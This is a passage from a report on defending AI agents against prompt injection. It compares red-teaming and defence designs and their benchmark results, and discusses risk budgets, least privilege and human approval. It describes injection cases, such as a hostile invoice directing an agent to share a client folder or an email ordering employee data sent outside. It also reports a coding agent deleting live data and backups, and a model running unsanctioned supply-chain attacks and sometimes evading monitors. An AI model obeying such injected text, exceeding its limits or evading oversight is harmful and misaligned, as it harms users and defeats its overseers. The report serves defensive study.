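GPT-Red can change only one tool response, or one set of ordinary files, in each task. This keeps the attacks realistic because most outsiders control only a small part of what an agent reads. But it also means that training doesn't directly cover attacks that combine several pieces of outside content. The number of these attacks grows faster than the number of direct pairs as an agent gains tools. The model may still resist them if it has learned to distrust each source separately, but a false supplier record and a matching invoice can both look harmless when the model reads them one at a time.

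Wallace and colleagues also assume that attackers can't alter trusted files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. This assumption is reasonable for a single run, but an exercise that starts with clean memory and stops when the current task ends can't reveal an injection that causes harm in a later session.

GPT-Red also edits only what tools return, not their descriptions, although Sakib and colleagues found that descriptions are the weaker point of some models. OpenAI could extend the training to cover descriptions, several altered sources or memory. Each extension would make the exercises longer or add more combinations to sample from, and nobody has published how much extra training that would take. GPT-Red has so far had less practice with attacks that involve images or take several turns, and Wallace and colleagues plan to add more of both.

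### Which side gains more from extra compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes to resist attacks and measured how attack success rates changed as each side used more computing power. Panfilov and colleagues summarise the conclusion as the attacker's compute scaling outpacing the defender's. In other words, when the defender doubles the computing power used for training, the attacker can make up for it by less than doubling the power used for attacks.

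This was true for every model they studied, but they also found signs that defenders might gain the advantage in the long run by training larger models. That would fit the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which investment favours the attacker first and the defender later. The experiments mostly used models much smaller than today's, on tasks such as recognising spam, where the model only has to choose the right label. The results may not carry over to an agent that reads dozens of documents and can take many actions.

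Tests on recent agents seem to conflict, partly because they differ in which side improved last. Gray Swan's stronger attacker, which appeared in Anthropic's results after the release of Opus 5, broke Opus 5 in every coding scenario. In OpenAI's test the defender had the advantage, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could revise individual attacks during the test but could not learn from a long training run against GPT-5.6. Nasr and colleagues also had the advantage of going last when they broke 12 published defences in 2025.

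OpenAI expects to repeat the cycle, using each more robust model to train a better attacker and each better attacker to train the next model. It has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, and attack success rates in the competition's scenarios have fallen with each new model. This is progress against one attacker, but to find out whether the defender is gaining overall, testers would have to measure each new model against the best attacker that anyone could train after its release.

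OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent main models, far more than most attackers could afford. But it pays for each training run once and can protect every user of the resulting model. It also gives GPT-Red information that outside attackers usually lack, such as the probabilities the defending model assigns to each word. In these respects OpenAI resembles Brian, Anderson's well-funded defender. GPT-5.6's results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that OpenAI can prevent many attacks without having found each one.

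Attackers can spread their costs too, because anyone can buy access to a released model, practise on it and send the same successful attack to thousands of people. They can keep improving their attacks between model releases, while the model itself stays the same. A developer can respond before the next release by updating probes and classifiers, or by limiting what the agent can do. For example, a payment function that refuses unapproved accounts works equally well however much compute an attacker used to write the fake payment request.

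## Defences that limit what the agent can do

Refusing payments to unapproved accounts protects a single action. Several research groups have tried to protect all of an agent's actions in a similar way, with software that restricts its tool calls to those the user's task needs. Four well-known designs differ mainly in who sets the restrictions and when.

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to pay this week's supplier invoices. One invoice contains hidden instructions to share the client folder with a stranger. The bank also requires a one-time password, which it sends to the user's mailbox. The defence has to stop the assistant from sharing the folder but let it fetch the password, although the user mentioned neither.

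### Choosing the tools in advance

Tool Filter acts before the assistant reads anything from outside. A language model reads the user's request and the full tool list, and selects the tools the task needs. The software removes the others, much as the router in Rai's pilot did, and the assistant then works normally. For the invoice task, the model would probably keep the tools for email, notes and payments. The assistant then couldn't share the client folder, because it would no longer have the file-sharing tool.

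*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that this approach ignores the arguments of a tool call, so it can only allow a tool completely or remove it. Like Rai's router, it therefore can't stop the invoice fraud.

### Turning the request into a program

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses two language models and a set of policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, explains the main parts. On the invoice task they would work like this:

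1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, extracts the details of each invoice and calls the payment tool.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an email, a "quarantined" model with no tools extracts it and returns it in a fixed format, such as an account number.
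4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and keeps track of the tags as the program uses the values.
5. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call. Each policy is a small function written in the programming language Python.

The hidden text can't add a call that shares the folder, because the privileged model never reads that text. It might make the quarantined model return a fraudster's account number, but the tag shows that the number came from an email, so the payment policy can block the payment.

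CaMeL's policies are essential to its security. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with them switched off, including on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file specified, and injected text took control of the agent. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

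The program can handle some surprises, such as by looking for a password if the bank asks for one, but only if the privileged model planned for them beforehand. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that such designs cannot solve tasks in which untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions, such as when a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says.

### Permission rules that change during the run

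In Progent, a model turns the user's request into a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "pay only these accounts". Software checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

The rules can change as the assistant gets new information. After a tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the rules might need updating. If so, it reads the result and proposes new rules. A solver then checks, one tool at a time, whether the new rules would allow any call the old ones blocked. If not, the software applies them automatically. Otherwise, the user must approve the change, either directly or through a setting they have chosen.

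If the hidden text tricks the model into proposing a rule that allows file sharing, the solver detects the extra permission and the user can refuse it. But fetching the one-time password may also need an extra permission, and the solver can't distinguish the legitimate request from the malicious one. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule updates needed approval. Progent reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) on that benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0% even when the software approved every request, and to zero when a person reviewed them.

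### A plan with a validator

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that starts with a plan but can depart from it. A planning model reads the request and writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of arguments for each call. Software then compares the assistant's calls with the plan.

DRIFT allows calls that aren't in the plan if they only read data. If an unplanned call would change data or contact someone else, a validating model checks whether it fits the user's intention, and DRIFT prompts the user about it if it doesn't. Before the assistant stores a tool result, another model, the isolator, removes any instructions in it that conflict with the user's request.

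The assistant could therefore read the email with the one-time password without special permission, but it would need the validator's approval to share the folder. Tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini show what each part contributes.

| Version | Utility without attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan and validator | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Plan, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 1.4% |

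The validator recovered most of the lost utility but let more attacks through. The isolator then stopped most of those. Agents with fixed plans did about as well as agents with adjustable plans on tasks of one or two steps, but much worse on tasks of three or more.

### How the work of writing rules grows

| Design | Once for each tool | For each task | During the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Filter | Nothing | A selection of tools | Nothing |
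| CaMeL | A policy for each harmful tool | A program | Tags and policy checks |
| Progent | Fixed rules, if the developer wants them | Rules for the tools needed | Rule updates and approvals |
| DRIFT | A label: read, write or execute | A plan and checklist | Judgements on risky departures |

None of these designs needs a separate rule for every pair of tools. When a developer doubles the assistant's tools, the direct pairs of entry point and harmful action quadruple, but the policies, rules and labels only about double. An exception would be a set of CaMeL policies that treated every source differently, which would need 12 entries for four reading tools and three acting tools, and 48 for eight and six. Developers can avoid this by sorting sources into a few classes, such as "the user" and "outsiders".

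The number of possible tasks grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 120 sets of three, and twenty form 1,140, so writing rules by hand for every kind of task becomes impractical. Shi and colleagues argue that a single set of rules for all tasks would be too permissive, because an action that one task requires may be an attack during another. If a model writes the rules as each request arrives, the work is proportional to the number of requests.

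The rules then depend on how well the model predicts what the task will need, and longer tasks give it more chances to be wrong. If Tool Filter left out each necessary tool 5% of the time, independently, it would leave out at least one on 14% of tasks that need three tools and 30% of tasks that need seven.

People also make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and Progent's guarantees depend on those rules being correct and complete (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026). Rules may be hard to reuse. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because the researchers couldn't adapt its interpreter and benchmark-specific policies without replacing the core of the defence.

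In some cases, no rule can block an attack without also blocking legitimate tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes an attack that uses a recipient called Lily, whom legitimate tasks also involve. Progent's list must either include Lily and let the attack through or exclude her and break those tasks.

Most of these defences also use more computing. On AgentDojo without attacks, GPT-4o-mini used 0.82 million tokens undefended, 2.37 million with DRIFT, 2.60 million with Progent and 6.09 million with CaMeL. Tool Filter reduced token use to 0.49 million because the model had fewer tool descriptions to read.

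### What a check can guarantee in a larger environment

Mediation can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of attack paths. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove one in *ROPE* for a design that checks the origin of sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. The check allows a value only if it appears in a source that the argument's rule accepts. Depending on the rule, the source may be the user's request, content from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or the user's own protected records.

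If the check allows a payment, the account number must appear in one of these sources. An outsider can't write to any of them, so the number can't have come only from an outsider. This holds regardless of how many malicious emails the agent reads, how they are worded, or how many steps it has taken. Such a check also stops risk from building up over a long run. As Shen and colleagues explain, it blocks the violations it covers before they take effect, although some risk remains if an earlier part of the system fails to extract the right rule.

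The proof holds only if the platform identifies senders correctly, the developer has listed every harmful tool and argument, and the protected records stay free of outsiders' text. A new tool can break the last condition, for example by copying supplier details from a web page into the list of approved accounts. Ma and colleagues therefore require a tool that writes to a record to follow rules at least as strict as those for any argument later filled from that record. A developer who adds a tool has to check which records it changes and which other tools rely on them, so some interactions between tools still have to be worked out during design.

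The guarantee also covers only part of the possible harm. In tests on two benchmarks with fixed attacks, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the assistant's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, the assistant sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive choice depend on content that anyone could write.

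Some attacks get past rules by corrupting data instead of giving instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that make outside text look like part of a trusted field. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 22.2% with Progent and 23.1% with CaMeL's normal policies. Stricter CaMeL policies stopped them all, but according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to define in real settings.

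### Tests on longer, less predictable tasks

Most earlier tests let an agent plan the whole task from the user's request. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required planning during the run. It introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such planning, covering shopping, code management on GitHub and daily life. The benchmark pairs these tasks with attacks in 560 combinations.

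| Average per task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Steps | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Every task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on a trained defence, gives as examples a one-time password check, a checkout confirmation and a form to fill in. A defence that ignores all outside instructions will fail these tasks.

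These are the results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections.

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| ProtectAI (injection detector) | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
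| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at first but became necessary later. CaMeL couldn't adapt its fixed program. Progent's permission errors accumulated over long runs until it blocked almost all the useful tools. DRIFT did better because it could revise its plan, but it still relied too much on the original. The detector couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

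DRIFT made it much harder for a red team to find a single failure in GPT-4o. A tester trying attack cases at random would need about 100 attempts on average to find one that succeeded, compared with about three without a defence. But with DRIFT, the agent completed only 18 of the 60 tasks, down from 32. CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because the agent completed no tasks with CaMeL.

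An evaluator who looked only at attack success would miss that DRIFT reduces the agent's utility far more on AgentDyn, the harder benchmark, than on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, DRIFT's attack success rate was 1.7% on AgentDojo and 0.8% on AgentDyn, so the defence seems to have become slightly more effective. But with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 90% as many tasks with DRIFT as without it on AgentDojo, and only 39% as many on AgentDyn.

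Meta SecAlign's attack success rate rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0%, and its utility under attack fell from about 80% to 53%. It has no fixed restrictions that would block the agent's steps, whether necessary or harmful.

### Whether complexity caused the losses

AgentDyn has about two-thirds more tools than AgentDojo and twice as many steps, while the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini loses when defended by DRIFT is six times as high, at 61% compared with 10%. These figures suggest that task losses from defence grow superlinearly with complexity, though the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to establish it.

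CaMeL's success depends most on whether a task requires planning during the run. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL does not let the agent replan after seeing intermediate results, which lowers its success rate. CaMeL would probably fail a task with an unforeseen step even if the agent had only five tools. It also greatly reduces the success rate on simpler tasks. In the *SecureClaw* (2026) tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for Progent.

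Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the unforeseen steps matter more than missing details in the request. They classify 22 of AgentDyn's tasks as fully specified, meaning the user names the action and all its arguments. Averaged over four models, undefended agents completed 47% of these tasks and agents with Tool Filter completed 6%. Agents with CaMeL completed none.

Li, Wen and colleagues also told the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask. Progent and DRIFT are designed to ask the user about doubtful actions, and DRIFT's own tests count such a request as a refusal. Agents using these defences might have completed more tasks if a user had been available to answer, but this would have taken up the user's time.

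The attacks were weak by current standards. They used a well-known template that was probably in newer models' training data, which is why Li, Wen and colleagues concentrated on older models. Without a defence, GPT-5-mini completed 65% of tasks, and the attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time. DRIFT cut task completion to 10% with almost no measured gain in security. It might show a larger benefit against a stronger attacker, such as one trained against its target.

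Comparisons within AgentDyn don't show a simple effect of size either. Attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded most often in the daily-life tasks, which had the fewest tools.

| Type of task | Tools | Average steps | ASR, undefended GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 27 | 6.3 | 69.5% |
| GitHub | 34 | 6.3 | 18.9% |
| Shopping | 39 | 9.3 | 25.0% |

Defences are equally inconsistent in how much they reduce the agent's ability to complete tasks. Compared with the undefended agent, DRIFT's worst result was with GPT-4o, where it reduced the shopping tasks completed from 10 of 20 to 3, and its best was with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it reduced them from 7 to 6.

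Undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack fell from 100% on two-step tasks to 23.6% on tasks with more than ten steps. The attack success rate rose until about six steps and then fell, possibly because an agent that gets lost in a long task also fails to carry out the attacker's instructions. If so, a more capable model might be easier to attack on tasks of the same length.

Testers could measure the effect of extra tools separately from the effect of unforeseen steps. They could first add unused tools to AgentDojo's existing tasks, then add an unforeseen step to the same tasks without changing the tools.

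### Replies and newer designs

DRIFT, which shares three authors with AgentDyn, added that benchmark to its evaluation. It acknowledges that all the defences do poorly on it and concludes that current designs fall well short of what practical use requires. Shi and colleagues revised Progent, but their main results cover AgentDojo and another benchmark of short tasks, not AgentDyn.

Newer designs lose much less utility. *Kairos* (2026), which checks actions at the boundary between the agent and the systems it uses, reports results on AgentDyn that can be compared with those for ROPE and DRIFT, all using GPT-4o.

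| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| ROPE | 45.0% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | 51.7% | 37.1% | 1.7% |

These results suggest that a large loss of utility may be avoidable on complex tasks. But with either new design, the agent still loses about a third of its utility under attack, and the designers ran the tests themselves.

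ROPE does better partly because it doesn't fix the order of tool calls. It starts with a table of default rules for sensitive arguments, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from the tool descriptions and the researchers reviewed. For each task, a model that reads only trusted information adjusts the rules. With GPT-4o-mini, utility was 46.7% without a defence, 25.0% with the default rules alone, and 36.7% after the adjustments, which therefore recovered about half the loss. Cheaper models made worse adjustments, which left utility no better than with the default rules.

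ROPE also withstood *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks on AgentDyn. The same attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% with the model Qwen3-235B. DRIFT relies on language models to judge some actions, and an attacker can look for wording that misleads them. ROPE's final check uses only fixed rules.

The office assistant's invoice task shows a limit that better engineering may not remove. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. ROPE refuses the payment because it can't distinguish the genuine number from one a fraudster inserted. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independent designs leave similar cases unresolved, including payments directed by a document, and treats this as a limit of tracking where data comes from. The office assistant faces the same problem when a new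 supplier sends its first invoice.

Designs that let an agent revise its plan also have to protect the information it uses to revise it. *Kaer* (2026) lets a team of agents change its plan when a subtask fails. When agents could report failures in free text, attackers had more success through these reports than through ordinary data. Kaer restricts the reports. With two GPT-5.6 models, it completed 8 of 14 test tasks.

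Coding agents need checks at a lower level, because a single tool can run any program. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks the requests that programs make to the operating system, and reduced the ASR from 99.4% to 10.6%. The other defences in its tests either let more attacks through or greatly reduced utility. One interfered with 72% of harmless tool calls and let the agent complete only 1% of its tasks.

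GAAP, a design by Stanley and colleagues, leaves the difficult decisions to the user. Developers specify once, for each tool, who receives the data sent through it. When the agent is about to send a private item to someone new, GAAP asks the user and remembers the answer. In their tests, it reduced task success by at most 10%. It protects only confidentiality, so it wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong account. The number of possible questions is the number of private items times the number of recipients, so it grows from 100 with ten of each to 400 with twenty of each. GAAP asks only the questions that come up, but an assistant that handles more data for more people will still interrupt its user more often, which makes careless approvals more likely.

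## How broadly an agent can safely be deployed

Before giving the office assistant another account or tool, its developer can decide how much harm would be acceptable and calculate the highest attack success rate that stays within that limit. The developer can then use this risk budget to work out how much testing a wider deployment needs and which restrictions would reduce that testing the most.

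### A budget of one compromise in a hundred years

Suppose the highest acceptable risk of a serious compromise, such as the assistant paying a fraudster, is 1% a year. The assistant reads 200 outside items a day, or 73,000 a year. If every item carries the same independent risk, that risk can be at most about 1.4 in 10 million. By the 3/N rule, a tester would have to run about 22 million randomly chosen items without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

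Nearly all of those items would be harmless. If one in 10,000 carries an attack, the assistant meets about 7.3 attacks a year, and the highest tolerable success rate is about 0.14% per attack. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 2,200 trials without a successful attack, as long as the test attacks are as good as the real ones. The one-in-10,000 share is a guess, and if attacks are ten times as common, the tolerable rate falls to 0.014% and the tester needs 22,000 trials.

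Published attack success rates are above this limit. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, 7.3 independent attacks a year would give a 3.6% annual chance of compromise. GPT-Red's success rate of just under 4% against GPT-5.6 would give a chance of about one in four. Both tests favoured the attacker, so the true risk may be much lower, but it could be higher for someone attackers single out.

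An assistant can meet the risk budget and still fail the test for it. If the true attack success rate is 0.1%, the yearly risk is 0.73%, but the assistant has only an 11% chance of getting through 2,200 trials without a failure.

If a company has 10,000 users and budgets for a 1% annual risk to each, it can expect about 100 compromised users a year. They might all be compromised on the same day if one fraudster sends everyone the same email.

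### What another account or tool uses up

In the table below, attacks succeed 0.1% of the time and one outside item in 10,000 carries one.

| What the assistant reads | Items a day | Attacks a year | Chance of compromise a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and web pages | 200 | 7.3 | 0.7% |
| The same, plus documents from outsiders | 300 | 11 | 1.1% |
| The same, plus a public group chat | 600 | 22 | 2.2% |

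The first addition alone exceeds the budget. But the risk from an account depends more on who can write to it than on how much it contains. If only trusted colleagues could edit the documents, and one document in a million carried an attack, the documents would add almost no risk.

A new acting tool brings in no new text, but it still uses up some of the budget because it gives attackers another goal, and they can choose the easiest one. If the developer lets the assistant edit the company's website, and attacks on that tool succeed 0.5% of the time, the yearly risk could rise from 0.7% to 3.6% as attackers switch to it.

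A cautious developer would therefore want every direct pair of entry point and harmful action to meet the limit. For the ten-tool assistant, that takes 2,200 trials for each of 12 pairs, or about 26,000 in total. If the developer doubles both kinds of tool and the assistant reads twice as many outside items, there are 48 pairs and the tolerable rate halves, so each pair needs about 4,400 trials. The total rises to roughly 210,000 trials, eight times as many as before, although finding one failure needn't take any longer.

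### Taking away an irreversible action

Tests in which no attack succeeds lower the upper bound on the attack success rate, but they don't change the rate itself. Unless testers find failures that the developer can fix, the assistant is as risky after 100,000 tests as it was before.

Removing an action lowers the risk directly. Suppose 80% of attackers want a payment, and the developer limits the payment tool to preparing drafts, which the user sends from the bank's own app. If those attackers give up, the assistant faces about 1.5 dangerous attacks a year instead of 7.3. The yearly risk falls from 0.7% to 0.15%, and about 440 trials are now enough to show that the assistant meets the budget. If they try to steal files instead, there may be as many compromises as before, although fewer will cost the user money. The user still has to check each draft.

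Developers can often let an agent keep an action but make it reversible, for example by moving files to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting them. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported incident in which a coding agent ran into mismatched login details in a test environment and ended up deleting a company's live data and backups with a single call. No attacker was involved. A delay on deleting backups would have protected the company whatever the agent's reason for the call.

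### Access for one task at a time

The oldest proposal for limiting breadth is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should have only the privileges needed to complete the job. OpenAI similarly advises users to limit an agent to the data a task needs, and to use its browser without signing in if, for instance, they are only researching a holiday. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also recommends explicit instructions over broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed."

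An attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 shows why broad instructions are risky. The user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and to check every source that might have information about a process for new employees. A malicious email claimed that the assistant was fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles and submit the details to an outside address. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing. The broad request probably helped it succeed, because looking up employee details seemed to be part of the job.

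Least privilege reduces the number of paths within each task, even if the assistant has many tools overall. Its main drawback is that the assistant becomes less useful when someone wrongly predicts what a task will need. It also works poorly for an always-on agent, which looks for ways to help before anyone asks and so has no specific task on which the software could base its permissions.

### Forbidding combinations of abilities

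Two well-known rules are based on what an agent's tools can do together, not on how many it has. One is Willison's 2025 advice to avoid the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can be tricked into leaking the data. The rule addresses data theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that deletes files or pays a fraudster.

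Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, also from 2025, widens the third ability to include any change to the outside world. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the following:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. Willison welcomed the wider rule but objected that an agent with only two of the abilities can still be dangerous. An agent that reads public web pages and edits public software could do a lot of damage without access to private data.

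The rules take little work to apply, because a developer only has to give each tool three yes-or-no labels. An agent with 20 tools needs 60 labels, however many chains the tools could form. But the rules become harder to satisfy as an agent gains tools. If each tool independently has a 20% chance of bringing in each ability, an agent with 5 tools has a 30% chance of having all three. That chance rises to 71% with 10 tools and 97% with 20. A broad agent will therefore nearly always need supervision or separate sessions.

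The office assistant breaks the Rule of Two whenever it pays an invoice, because it reads an outsider's email, has access to the user's accounts and sends money. Splitting the work into two sessions helps only if the sessions don't share memory.

### Asking the user first

An agent can keep a dangerous ability if a person must approve its use, and both Meta and OpenAI rely on human approval for consequential actions. If the user stops 90% of fraudulent payments, the risk of one going through falls tenfold.

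People may pay less attention as requests become more frequent. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it shows how used to approving people can get. Browser warnings provide better evidence. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million of them. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. People's attention therefore depends heavily on which warning they see and how it is designed.

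User approval could become much less effective as an agent gains tools. Suppose doubling an agent's tools doubles the attacks it faces and the questions it asks, and the user, tired of the questions, stops 60% of fraudulent actions instead of 90%. The share that gets through rises from 10% to 40%, and the number of fraudulent actions that get through rises eightfold. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how approval errors grow with the number of tools. A developer can limit the problem by having the agent ask only about irreversible actions.

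Even a careful user can't tell whether a new supplier's account number is genuine without checking it elsewhere.

### Expanding in stages

A developer can also start with few users, tools and accounts, and add more as evidence builds up. Self-driving cars are a useful precedent. A manufacturer defines a car's "operational design domain", the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. California's rules have required manufacturers to declare these limits and certify that the car can't drive itself outside them. Waymo has opened its driverless service one city at a time.

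Real use can provide more evidence than a laboratory can. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This figure also follows from the 3/N rule, and only cars on real roads are likely to drive that far. Similarly, 1,000 users of the office assistant would give it 22 million outside items in 109 days. However, the developer would have to notice every compromise, and the early users would bear the losses.

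The comparison with cars has limits. An attacker can search for the emails that the assistant handles worst, whereas rain doesn't adapt to a car's weaknesses. A clean record with 1,000 users may also be weak evidence that an agent is safe with a million, because a popular agent attracts better attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) notes that the company's browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for users. One successful injection may also work on every copy of an agent, while a car's failures are usually separate events.

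Limits on where a system may operate are in some ways easier to enforce for agents than for self-driving cars. Software can block any account that isn't on a list more reliably than a car can detect that fog is getting too thick. But no list can cover everything an email might contain, so an assistant limited to one tested mailbox can still receive a message unlike anything in its tests.

Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra show why an agent needs new tests for each new environment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, however, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise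 more often than Sol did. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

The institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so 29.2% is not a forecast for any product. Still, a developer who had seen only OpenAI's figure would not have expected the result. It also involved no prompt injection, so a risk budget needs to include harm the agent causes without an attacker.

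### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents, on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Less than a day earlier, it had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. At first, only subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan could use dots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them.

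On December 2, as part of a staged expansion, OpenAI opened its agent, dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. On the same day, dots gained the ability to sign in to websites with saved passwords, and US subscribers on the cheaper plan got a feature for making purchases with their approval. If problems appear, it may be hard to tell whether they come from the new users or the new abilities.

By default, a dot combines all three abilities in Meta's rule once a user has connected an email account, since it can read outsiders' messages, see private data and act. OpenAI limits it in several ways. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) gives these details from the company's help pages:

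- Users have to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password.
- A dot should ask before it makes a payment or a booking.
- With a login saved in the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password.
- Users can make the dot ask before it opens each new website. OpenAI doesn't recommend the setting that always allows access.

OpenAI also lets users write their own rules for a dot, and a separate check reviews actions before the dot takes them.

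Requiring users to transfer money themselves prevents the dot from taking an irreversible action, so it probably protects them more than any improvement in the model's resistance to prompt injection. The sign-in rule is weaker because the user approves a login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. This avoids repeated questions, but one approval can cover many later visits, including those after the dot has read a malicious page.

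Memory is another weak point. Xcelcor reports that users can't view or delete a dot's individual memories, and that turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't erase the memories the dot already has. A user who suspected that an email had planted a false preference couldn't find and remove just that entry.

OpenAI tells users that its defences reduce the risk from injected instructions but don't eliminate it. Its safety overview says Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol and much less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. It gives no success rates for injections, so readers can't use it alone to work out a risk budget for Astra. The overview also predates dots and describes the model rather than the finished agent connected to a user's accounts.

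OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour. But according to the overview, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

Ortiz reports that each dot will get its own email address and that OpenAI is working on letting dots join meetings. Both would add entry points. Unless OpenAI restricts who can email a dot, a stranger who learns its address will be able to send text straight to the agent.

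### What breadth is good for

A developer could meet almost any risk budget by offering an agent that does nothing, so the benefits of breadth have to count too. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a television the user recently bought is on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, it has to see the purchase, read a public website and contact the shop. Removing any one of these abilities would make the agent safer, but it could no longer arrange the refund. Ortiz had been sceptical of such agents until a dot began to point out useful things without being asked.

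Broader access can also help with security. An assistant that sees a supplier's earlier payments as well as its invoice can notice that the account number has changed. Whether this outweighs the extra exposure to attack depends on the task.

Use by real people also gives defenders information they can't get from their own tests. Defenders learn which accounts people connect and which questions they answer carelessly, and they see attacks that nobody at the company thought of. Developers can then use those attacks in training. TechRepublic reports that one type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. That attack came from a laboratory, though, so a company can also learn a lot before it exposes any users.

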